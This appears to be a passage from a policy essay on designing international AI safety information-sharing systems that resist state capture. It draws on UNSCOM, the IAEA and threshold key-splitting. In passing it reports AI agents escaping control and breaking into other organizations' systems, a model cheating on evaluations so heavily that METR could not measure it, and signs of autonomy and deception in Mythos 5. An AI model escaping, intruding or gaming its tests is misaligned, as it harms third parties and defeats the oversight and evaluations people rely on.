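The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that can shut a company out of defence work. The dispute began when Anthropic sought assurances that the government would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, but on 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation two to one. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills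 Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026).

The appeals court accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Here the US government was the one worried about a chokepoint. The Pentagon feared depending on a supplier that could change or restrict what it supplied, much as China feared depending on GPS. The case matters for safety information because the federal government also wants AI companies to tell its testers what their unreleased models can do. A company that has seen the government punish a competitor over one disagreement may be more careful about what it volunteers, or may feel less free to refuse.

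Chinese companies that could not import the best American chips had been using them in data centres abroad. A US rule on remote chip access, which took effect on 19 November, restricts this exit option. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (November 2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that advanced chips now need a licence if they go into data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The Business Times reported in November, citing unnamed sources, that the Chinese developer Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost this access entirely. That estimate gives some idea of *L*, the loss from exclusion, though a company hoping for softer rules has reason to stress the damage.

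China's draft export controls, published on 16 October, would let it withhold its own technology. They cover 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, October 2026) reports that the draft would restrict deploying certain models overseas but not using them through a website or app. The draft exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases, so published Chinese safety research could still circulate. But if an unpublished safety technique overlaps with a listed technology, a Chinese laboratory might need permission before helping foreign researchers test or apply it. China's commerce ministry says that one aim is to prevent misuse and that most AI technology will stay freely exportable.

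The Pentagon used its power as a customer, and the American and Chinese rules control goods and technology, so none of these three measures involved a government weaponizing a channel for AI safety information. There is no public evidence that any state has used incident reports, test results or the network of institutes to coerce or spy on another. That is only mildly reassuring, because most of the channels are less than three years old, and SWIFT's customers took almost five years to learn that the US Treasury was searching their messages.

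The nearest thing to a warning is a case inside the United States. California's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in and other incidents (CBS News, *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*, 2026), and sued the company on 16 November. The complaint alleges that OpenAI officials told the attorney general's office that the company had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, then refused to give details of all the incidents the company knew about. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that it had published a detailed technical report, notified the affected organizations and engaged constructively with the office. The company also said that every major AI laboratory had found the same problem.

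A figure that OpenAI gave to officials is now an allegation against it. The figure came out in an investigation, not through the SB 53 portal, and a state enforcing its own consumer law against a local company is not weaponized interdependence. But SB 53 has no equivalent of the rule that stops the FAA from using pilots' reports to punish them, and the attorney general, who brought this case, is also one of the officials who may pass SB 53 incident reports to other parts of government. Other companies' lawyers will have noticed, and if those companies respond by reporting only what the law requires, California will learn very little, because the law did not require even the Hugging Face break-in to be reported.

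## Designing AI information systems that resist capture

A good design for sharing AI safety information can reduce what a state gains by using its power over the people and computers on its territory, and make that power harder to use secretly. No design can remove the state's power over them.

Members can also capture a shared body through the staff and equipment they lend it, a route the six earlier cases barely cover. UN weapons inspectors in Iraq depended heavily on borrowed staff and equipment in the 1990s.

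### Borrowed staff and equipment in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, checked Iraq's compliance on nuclear weapons, and a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), checked the rest.

Iraq denied for four years that it had ever had a biological weapons programme, and inspectors had to search for what it was hiding. UNSCOM needed satellite images and listening equipment, which governments supplied. It also relied mainly on staff whom governments lent and paid, according to the United Nations (2000) plan for its successor. Its teams held briefings at an American base in Bahrain before and after each inspection. TIME reported that Scott Ritter, a leading inspector and former US Marine, persuaded Israel's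 intelligence agency to supply radio scanners, which inspectors carried around Iraq in backpacks.

In early 1999, newspapers reported that the United States had used the inspections to spy. Three accounts from that time help to separate what officials confirmed from what others alleged: Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*, Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* and CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*

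| Claim | Public evidence | Official response |
|---|---|---|
| The US installed equipment to intercept the coded radio messages of Iraq's security services | The Clinton administration confirmed it | UNSCOM had asked for it, and UN resolutions called for such help |
| The US gave UNSCOM only the intercepts relevant to weapons and kept the rest | A newspaper report, which officials defended | Iraq was to blame, because the same units guarded its weapons and its rulers |
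| The intercepts helped the US choose targets for its air strikes of December 1998 | Newspaper reports based on sources in the UN secretary-general's office | A spokesman denied only that the US had used them for "regime-change activities" |
| From 1996, US technicians hid antennas in UNSCOM's camera system to listen to Iraqi commanders, without telling UNSCOM | A *Washington Post* report based on unnamed officials and documents | The White House would not comment directly; the UN secretary-general and both of UNSCOM's heads denied knowing of it |
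| CIA officers on an inspection team may have organized a coup attempt in June 1996 | Ritter's word | The White House questioned his reliability |

The first two claims are enough to show purpose expansion. The United States received the raw intercepts, decided which ones UNSCOM should see, and kept the others. UNSCOM had agreed to the equipment but had no control over the intercepts it was not shown. If the *Post* was right about the antennas, the United States could hide them because its own technicians installed and maintained the camera system.

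Iraq had already banned the inspections in August 1998, and UNSCOM withdrew its staff just before the December air strikes, so the spying reports did not end the inspections. But the reports discredited UNSCOM while the Security Council was deciding whether to send it back. In December 1999 the Council voted to replace it by 11 votes to none, with four abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Establishes New Monitoring Commission for Iraq* (1999). Inspectors did not return to Iraq until November 2002.

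The new body, UNMOVIC, had rules that addressed the scandal. The Security Council's *UN Resolution 1284* made its staff international civil servants, who could not take instructions from any government. The UN paid them, and UNMOVIC's head had to approve any expert a government offered free of charge. UNMOVIC moved its transit base to Cyprus and bought commercial satellite images in addition to those it received from the United States and France.

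*Seeking the Truth* (Powell, 2004) quotes the rule that Hans Blix, the head of UNMOVIC, set for dealing with intelligence agencies: "There should be only one-way traffic." Agencies could tell inspectors where to look but could expect nothing in return. Blix thought Iraq had good reason to fear that inspectors would pass on the locations of its conventional weapons, which would then become targets. Even so, he later said that inspectors had probably told agencies whether their tips were correct. UNMOVIC's rules changed whom the staff worked for, but inspectors still needed information from governments.

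### Iran's accusations against the IAEA

In a confidential report of 31 May 2025, the IAEA accused Iran of collecting and analysing the agency's secret documents. It said it had "conclusive evidence", while Iran called the charge slanderous and said the agency had offered no proof, according to NDTV's *Iran Obtaining Confidential Docs Shows Poor Cooperation*.

Iran soon made the opposite accusation. TASS's *IAEA cooperated with Israel against Iran* reported an unnamed Iranian intelligence source's claim that the IAEA had passed Israel confidential Iranian letters and the names of nuclear scientists, whom assassins later killed. The source said Iran had learned this from secret Israeli files. Gambrell (2025), in *Iran claims without evidence that it took Israeli nuclear files*, noted that the intelligence minister had offered no evidence that Iran had obtained such files.

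On 12 June, Iranian media published images of documents. According to Iran International's *Iranian media says alleged document trove points to Israel-IAEA collusion* (2025), they included e-mails about panel discussions and a 2016 letter in which Israel's ambassador asked Rafael Grossi, now the IAEA's head, for a meeting. A digital-security specialist doubted that the documents were authentic, partly because the page numbers were in Persian-Arabic script. Even if genuine, they do not show anyone passing on secrets, and Grossi did not run the agency until 2019.

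The accusation therefore remains unproven. It also came at a convenient time for Iran, since Western governments were planning a resolution that week to declare the country in breach of its nuclear obligations. But the IAEA has not published its evidence against Iran either, so outsiders cannot judge that charge.

Israel attacked Iran on 13 June. The IAEA (2025) reported that it stopped inspections, withdrew all its inspectors by the end of the month, and received no further accounts of Iran's nuclear material. On 2 July, Iran passed a law suspending cooperation. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that by November 2026 inspectors had still not returned to the bombed sites, and that in the previous quarter they had visited only the Bushehr power plant. The agency could not account for 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as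 much as 60 percent, which is close to weapons grade.

Iran's main stated reason for keeping inspectors out is the threat of further attacks, not leaks. However, Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports that Iran also stressed confidentiality after the United States offered up to $20 million for information about its nuclear programme. A week earlier, the head of Iran's atomic energy organization had again accused Grossi of passing information to Iran's enemies, according to Prensa Latina's *Iran accuses IAEA of sharing information with its adversaries* (2026), which gives no evidence for the accusation.

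The agency's confidential reports do leak to journalists. Reuters saw the May 2025 report, and Associated Press saw the November 2026 report on the day member states received it. These leaks do not support Iran's claim about the scientists, but they mean the agency cannot promise that a rival's spies will not see its confidential reports.

The two disputes suggest that an AI body should pay its own staff and let members inspect its equipment. It could also keep a log of who opened each document, which members could check and nobody could alter without being detected. The log would help members test an accusation like Iran's, though it would not record what an employee told someone by phone.

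### Collecting less and limiting its use

An AI incident centre cannot leak information it does not hold. If it receives 20 detailed reports a month and keeps them for five years, it will hold 1,200 that could be stolen or obtained by court order. Deleting them after six months would reduce that to 120. NASA's practice of destroying pilots' names is the best precedent for collecting and keeping less.

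A serious drawback is that analysts cannot go back to the details, and nobody knows in advance which ones will matter. *Access is Not Safety* (Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey) describes how Anthropic re-examined its earlier hacking tests after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and found three cases in which its models had got onto the internet and penetrated other organizations. Anthropic could find these cases only because it still had the records.

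One compromise is for the company to keep the full record, with a duty to preserve it, and for the centre to hold a summary and a cryptographic fingerprint, which is a short number calculated from the record. If the company later edits the record, it will no longer match the fingerprint, so the centre can detect the change. The company could still destroy the record or leave something out from the start.

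A treaty or statute could limit how officials use the information the centre holds, allowing them to use reports for warnings and repairs but not for fines, trade restrictions or espionage. The ban on using pilots' reports in enforcement supports this approach, as do the EU–US limits on searches of bank data. The Iraqi case adds the problem of surplus information, since American officials argued that they could not avoid collecting material about the regime while looking for weapons. A useful limit would therefore require the shared body to receive everything first and delete whatever falls outside its purpose.

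These limits may require officials to set aside evidence of real wrongdoing. They also work only if the government obeys them, and a legislature can repeal its own law. A treaty makes repeal more visible and gives other members a reason to stop sharing, but it cannot stop a government that is willing to break it.

### Choosing the host and paying for it

Pilots trusted NASA partly because it could not punish them. An AI centre could earn trust the same way if it analysed reports but could not fine, license or sanction anyone. The United States, however, set up its AI testing institute inside the Department of Commerce, which also administers export controls. A foreign laboratory that reports a weakness to the institute has reason to wonder who else in the department will learn of it.

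Separating the two roles means paying for a second organization and passing information between the two organizations. A government may still be able to reach the host, because a private or national body is subject to local courts. An international organization can have legal immunity for its archives, as UN agencies generally do, but SWIFT has no such immunity.

A neutral host could also protect a company that reports a dangerous practice but continues it. Treating all members alike can also waste effort. Critics once complained that the IAEA spent more time inspecting Canada than Libya, and the agency compared itself to airport security, which screens everyone. It later accepted that it should also consider a country's overall record.

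The best answer is to protect the report but not the conduct it describes, so that a regulator can still act on evidence it finds elsewhere. That may not be enough for AI, because the company often holds all the evidence. The host could therefore have one narrow duty to tell the regulator, without handing over the report, when a company has left a serious hazard unrepaired past a deadline. Some companies would report less, but without this duty a known danger could continue indefinitely.

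Funding is another source of control, as the near-collapse of the CVE list of software flaws showed. Suppose a centre costs $20 million a year and no member may pay more than 15 percent of that. The centre needs at least seven contributors, and it loses at most $3 million a year if the largest one leaves. A reserve of $6 million would cover that loss for two years. The drawback is a smaller budget or higher bills for poorer members.

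A cap on cash payments would not have protected UNSCOM, because governments gained influence by providing free experts and equipment. A cap on contributions to an AI centre should therefore include the value of lent staff, software and computing power. The main objection is that only a few governments and companies have the necessary skills, so a strict cap could leave the centre independent but unable to understand the reports it receives.

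### Copies for every member and signed results

If every member holds a copy of the shared records, the host cannot cut anyone off from the archive. The seismic monitoring system comes close to this, because all signatories can receive its readings. Copying AI incident reports is riskier than copying seismic readings, because each additional copy could be stolen. Encryption reduces that risk but does not remove it. Members cannot recall a copy from a government that has turned hostile, so the encryption has to hold for as long as the contents are dangerous.

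A testing machine could digitally sign each result along with the model's version, the test and the time, as seismic stations sign their readings, so that any later change to a score could be detected. Members would have to protect the signing keys and guard against hidden messages in the signatures.

As with seismic readings, a result can have a genuine signature and still be wrong. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey report that METR, an independent evaluator, could not reliably measure one OpenAI model because it cheated so much on the tests. A machine could still have signed those scores. A company could also submit a weaker version of its model for testing. Repeating tests in different laboratories gives some protection only if the laboratories use different methods. Thurnherr warns of a research "monoculture", in which institutes share so much that they all rely on the same approach. They could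 then all miss the same danger.

The Open Skies Treaty deals well with the problem of trusting a rival's equipment. Bucknall and colleagues explain that the observed country may inspect the other side's aircraft before takeoff or supply its own for the flight. An AI treaty could likewise let a company or host government examine the testing software and run it on its own machines. The testers would then need a way to check that the host had not tampered with those machines. Sharing control of equipment this way shifts part of the problem from the host to the testers, but both sides can see where it lies.

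### Seven custodians and five keys

Suppose an AI company has to report that an unreleased model escaped from a test. It immediately sends every member a short warning. Because the detailed report could help an attacker, the company encrypts it before giving every member a copy. It then splits the key into seven shares and sends one to each of seven custodians in different jurisdictions. Any five custodians can rebuild the key together. Each report has its own key, so opening one does not expose the others.

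The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the method in 1979. It is easiest to follow when two shares are enough to recover the secret. The secret is the point where a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each custodian receives a different point on that line. Any two custodians can draw the line from their points and find the secret, but one custodian alone cannot, because lines through a single point can cross the axis anywhere.

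This example uses remainders after division by 11. The secret is 6 and the company picks a random slope of 3, so custodian *x* receives the remainder of 6 + 3*x*. Custodian 1 receives 9 and custodian 2 receives 1. Together they calculate the slope as 1 − 9 = −8, which is equivalent to 3, and then the secret as 9 − 3 = 6. Custodian 1 alone learns nothing about the secret, because a share of 9 fits every possible secret from 0 to 10, each with a different slope.

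To require five shares, the company replaces the line with a curve:

*y* = *s* + *ax* + *bx*² + *cx*³ + *dx*⁴

Here *s* is the secret key, and the company chooses the other four coefficients at random. Determining the curve takes five points, and knowing only four leaves every value of *s* equally likely. Four colluding custodians therefore learn nothing about the key, however much computing power they have. But if three custodians refuse to help, the other four cannot open the report.

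If opening a report takes *t* of the seven shares, then 8 − *t* custodians can block it. The table shows the effect of changing *t*, assuming that custodians act independently and that each has a 10 percent chance of wrongly giving up its share and, separately, a 10 percent chance of refusing or failing to answer a proper request.

| Shares needed | Custodians who can block | Chance of secret reading | Chance that a proper request fails |
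|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 2.6% | 0.02% |
| 4 | 4 | 0.27% | 0.27% |
| 5 | 3 | 0.02% | 2.6% |
| 6 | 2 | 0.0006% | 15% |
| 7 | 1 | 0.00001% | 52% |

The right threshold depends on how harmful each failure is relative to the other. With these probabilities, five is best if a secret reading is between 9 and 729 times as harmful as a failed request. If the two are about equally harmful, four is better. A report that describes how to build a weapon might justify five or six, whereas one that defenders need within hours might justify four.

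The weakest part of the calculation is its assumption that custodians decide independently. If three of them belong to one military alliance, a single political decision can block every report. For the five-of-seven rule to work as intended, no bloc should hold more than two shares, so the custodians must come from at least four blocs. Custodians should also avoid storing their shares with the same cloud company. Even custodians in seven different countries may not decide independently, since American sanctions threats led SWIFT to act against the wishes of the EU.

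Cryptography also leaves several problems untouched:

- **Legal compulsion.** A government can order the company to hand over the original report, or order a local custodian to refuse a request. Five governments acting together can open anything.
- **False or missing reports.** Encryption protects a lie as well as it protects the truth, and it cannot make a silent company report.
- **Leaks after opening.** Whoever reads the report can copy or describe it, as the IAEA's experience with journalists suggests.
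- **Traffic patterns.** A long report that a company files at midnight reveals that something serious has happened. Fixed lengths and routine dummy reports can hide this, at the price of extra work.

The table shows that the machinery of a dispersed system need not be slow, although critics say such systems are. If a single custodian fails to answer 10 percent of the time, a five-of-seven system fails only 2.6 percent of the time, because it can work without two of its custodians. Delay is more likely to come from lawyers and ministers in seven capitals, who may all hesitate for the same reason. Sending the short warning without anyone's permission avoids most of the harm from that delay, but members would still wait for the details they need to repair a complicated fault.

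### Suspending members, reviewing changes and leaving

On 2 June 2026, Anthropic gave European organizations, including the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to Claude Mythos 5, a model that could help them find flaws in their own software. Ten days later, the US Department of Commerce ordered the company to cut off access for every foreign national. Washington lifted the order on 1 July. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, who describe the episode, say the reason given for the order proved overstated.

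A shared AI system could make such sudden exclusion harder by listing the grounds for suspension in advance. The accuser would have to present evidence, a large majority would have to agree, and neither the accuser nor the accused would vote. Each suspension would expire unless members renewed it, a rule similar to the 120-day limit on denying American weather data. Suspended members would still receive urgent warnings, since an escaped model can cause harm in any country.

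The drawback is that a member caught leaking could keep receiving sensitive reports while the others deliberate. An emergency rule could stop detailed reports for 14 days, but members could misuse that too. A more basic problem is that suspension rules protect access to what the system already holds but do little to protect access to its sources. No such rule would have prevented the June order, because Washington gave it to an American company and not to a shared body.

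Changes in membership or data need a separate safeguard because either can turn a harmless system into a useful target, and every new recipient adds to the risk of a leak. A mandatory review would block any new group of members or type of data until existing members had approved it. The seismic system did something similar before it began supplying data permanently to tsunami centres.

Reviews take time and can become a formality, especially when the reviewers want the new data. A fixed end date would help, because members would have to vote to continue an expansion instead of organizing against it. Early decisions are worth keeping reversible because, as Thurnherr notes, an institute may find a strategy harder to correct once it has shared it with several partners. She also expects her sharing rules to need frequent changes.

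Members also need a workable way to leave, which requires open file formats, a copy of past records, and enough trained staff to run tests at home. These make a substitute system cheaper to build, which weakens any threat of exclusion, but members pay twice for some of the same work. An easy exit also helps governments that want to avoid scrutiny, although Iran's conduct since 2025 shows that legal obligations alone cannot keep inspectors inside a country that refuses them.

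Records and test software are fairly cheap to replace, but early access to the strongest models is not. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey propose that mid-sized states build such models together, sharing their computing power, energy, researchers and data. Distributed training, which lets data centres in different countries train the same model, makes this more practical than it used to be. Members would have guaranteed access to the partnership's models and a say in how they are trained.

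Such a partnership would face large obstacles. Europe has about a tenth of the operational AI computing power of the United States, and Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey expect a substantial gap to last through 2030. Nobody has yet demonstrated the newest distributed methods at the scale of the largest models. For the next few years, the partnership could probably reduce its members' dependence but not end it.

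### Access as a reward for good behaviour

Some leverage may be useful, although most of these designs treat it as a danger to be limited. If only laboratories that follow safety rules receive early warnings and test results, more laboratories have a reason to comply. The nuclear non-proliferation treaty contains a similar bargain, in which states that give up nuclear weapons and accept inspections can get help with civil nuclear power. On this view, unconditional access rewards countries that take information and contribute nothing.

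The opposing argument is that conditions on access destroy the trust that makes people report. A member that could lose access will hide its mistakes and build a substitute. Withholding a warning can also hurt people outside the dispute, such as the users of a careless company's model or another firm that the model attacks.

The evidence from Iraq on whether pressure works is mixed. The Security Council banned all purchases of Iraqi oil and expected the ban to produce a quick and complete declaration, but it did not. In 2002, an American military build-up helped persuade Iraq to readmit inspectors, though the pressure did not make Iraq's statements believable.

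The bargain also became hard to complete. Iraq had secretly destroyed most of its banned weapons in 1991, without inviting the inspectors, and later could not prove it. By the late 1990s the IAEA believed that Iraq could not rebuild its nuclear programme for a very long time, but the United States would not close the nuclear file. A state has less reason to cooperate when it sees no reliable way to earn the reward.

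Let *v* be the yearly value of access, *c* the cost of complying, and *p* the chance that the gatekeeper keeps its side of the bargain. Compliance pays only if *pv* is greater than *c*. If access is worth $10 million and compliance costs $6 million, members need to believe that *p* is above 60 percent. Each time the gatekeeper cuts off a member for an unrelated political reason, *p* falls for the other members too. An exit option lowers *v*, so designs that protect members from coercion also weaken any reward for good behaviour.

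The better compromise is to share urgent warnings unconditionally and attach conditions only to extra benefits, such as early access to models or free computing power. Those conditions should be narrow enough for outsiders to check. Sharing warnings unconditionally gives up some leverage over a reckless laboratory, but the laboratory cannot fix a flaw it does not know about.

### What rivals have managed to share

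Information meant to improve safety can also spread dangerous capabilities. In the strongest precedents for cooperation, rivals reduced this risk by sharing verification methods, or the use of a technology, while withholding its most dangerous parts. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured each other's nuclear explosions to test ways of checking compliance with a treaty. Bucknall and colleagues cite it as a step towards arms control.

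American nuclear laboratories later worked with Chinese ones from 1994 to 1999 and with Russian ones from 1994 to 2005. They exchanged techniques for storing and tracking nuclear material, and generally shared protocols and principles rather than weapon designs. These precautions did not protect the Chinese programme, which ended amid political controversy over the Cox Report, in which a committee of the US Congress accused China of stealing nuclear secrets.

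Members of INTELSAT, an international satellite consortium founded in 1964, shared the satellites' cost and profits and built their own ground stations. A few countries controlled the launches, because the rockets resembled long-range missiles. An AI partnership could similarly share the use of a model without giving every member its weights. But INTELSAT began when the United States had a clear lead in communications satellites, and it limited the spread of missile technology partly by creating a hub that many countries depended on.

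Encryption standards are the best argument for openness. The US government chose the Advanced Encryption Standard through a public competition in which researchers around the world tried to break the candidates. Publishing the design did little to help attackers because the standard's security depends on secret keys. Intelligence agencies have tried to secretly insert weaknesses into other standards, which is a reason to let many independent experts examine a shared method.

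This supports Bucknall and colleagues' judgement that verification and common protocols suit rivals better than most other AI safety work. Experts don't need to see a company's model to examine a method for checking how it was trained. Thurnherr suggests that agreed definitions of an AI incident could make it easier to set up an international reporting system later. Members could start with these definitions and add sensitive reports only after the custodians, signatures and suspension rules had worked in practice.

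The problem would be harder for a partnership of mid-sized states. It would reduce dependence on the United States and China by creating another developer of powerful models, but that would also mean more people and data centres to secure against theft. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey accept that such a partnership would not favour safety by default, and note that the British AI Security Institute saw worrying signs of autonomy and deception in Mythos 5, which Europe had badly wanted to use. If the partners built an equally capable model, they would have to find and control such behaviour themselves and decide how much of what they learned to share with the countries they had set out to become independent of.
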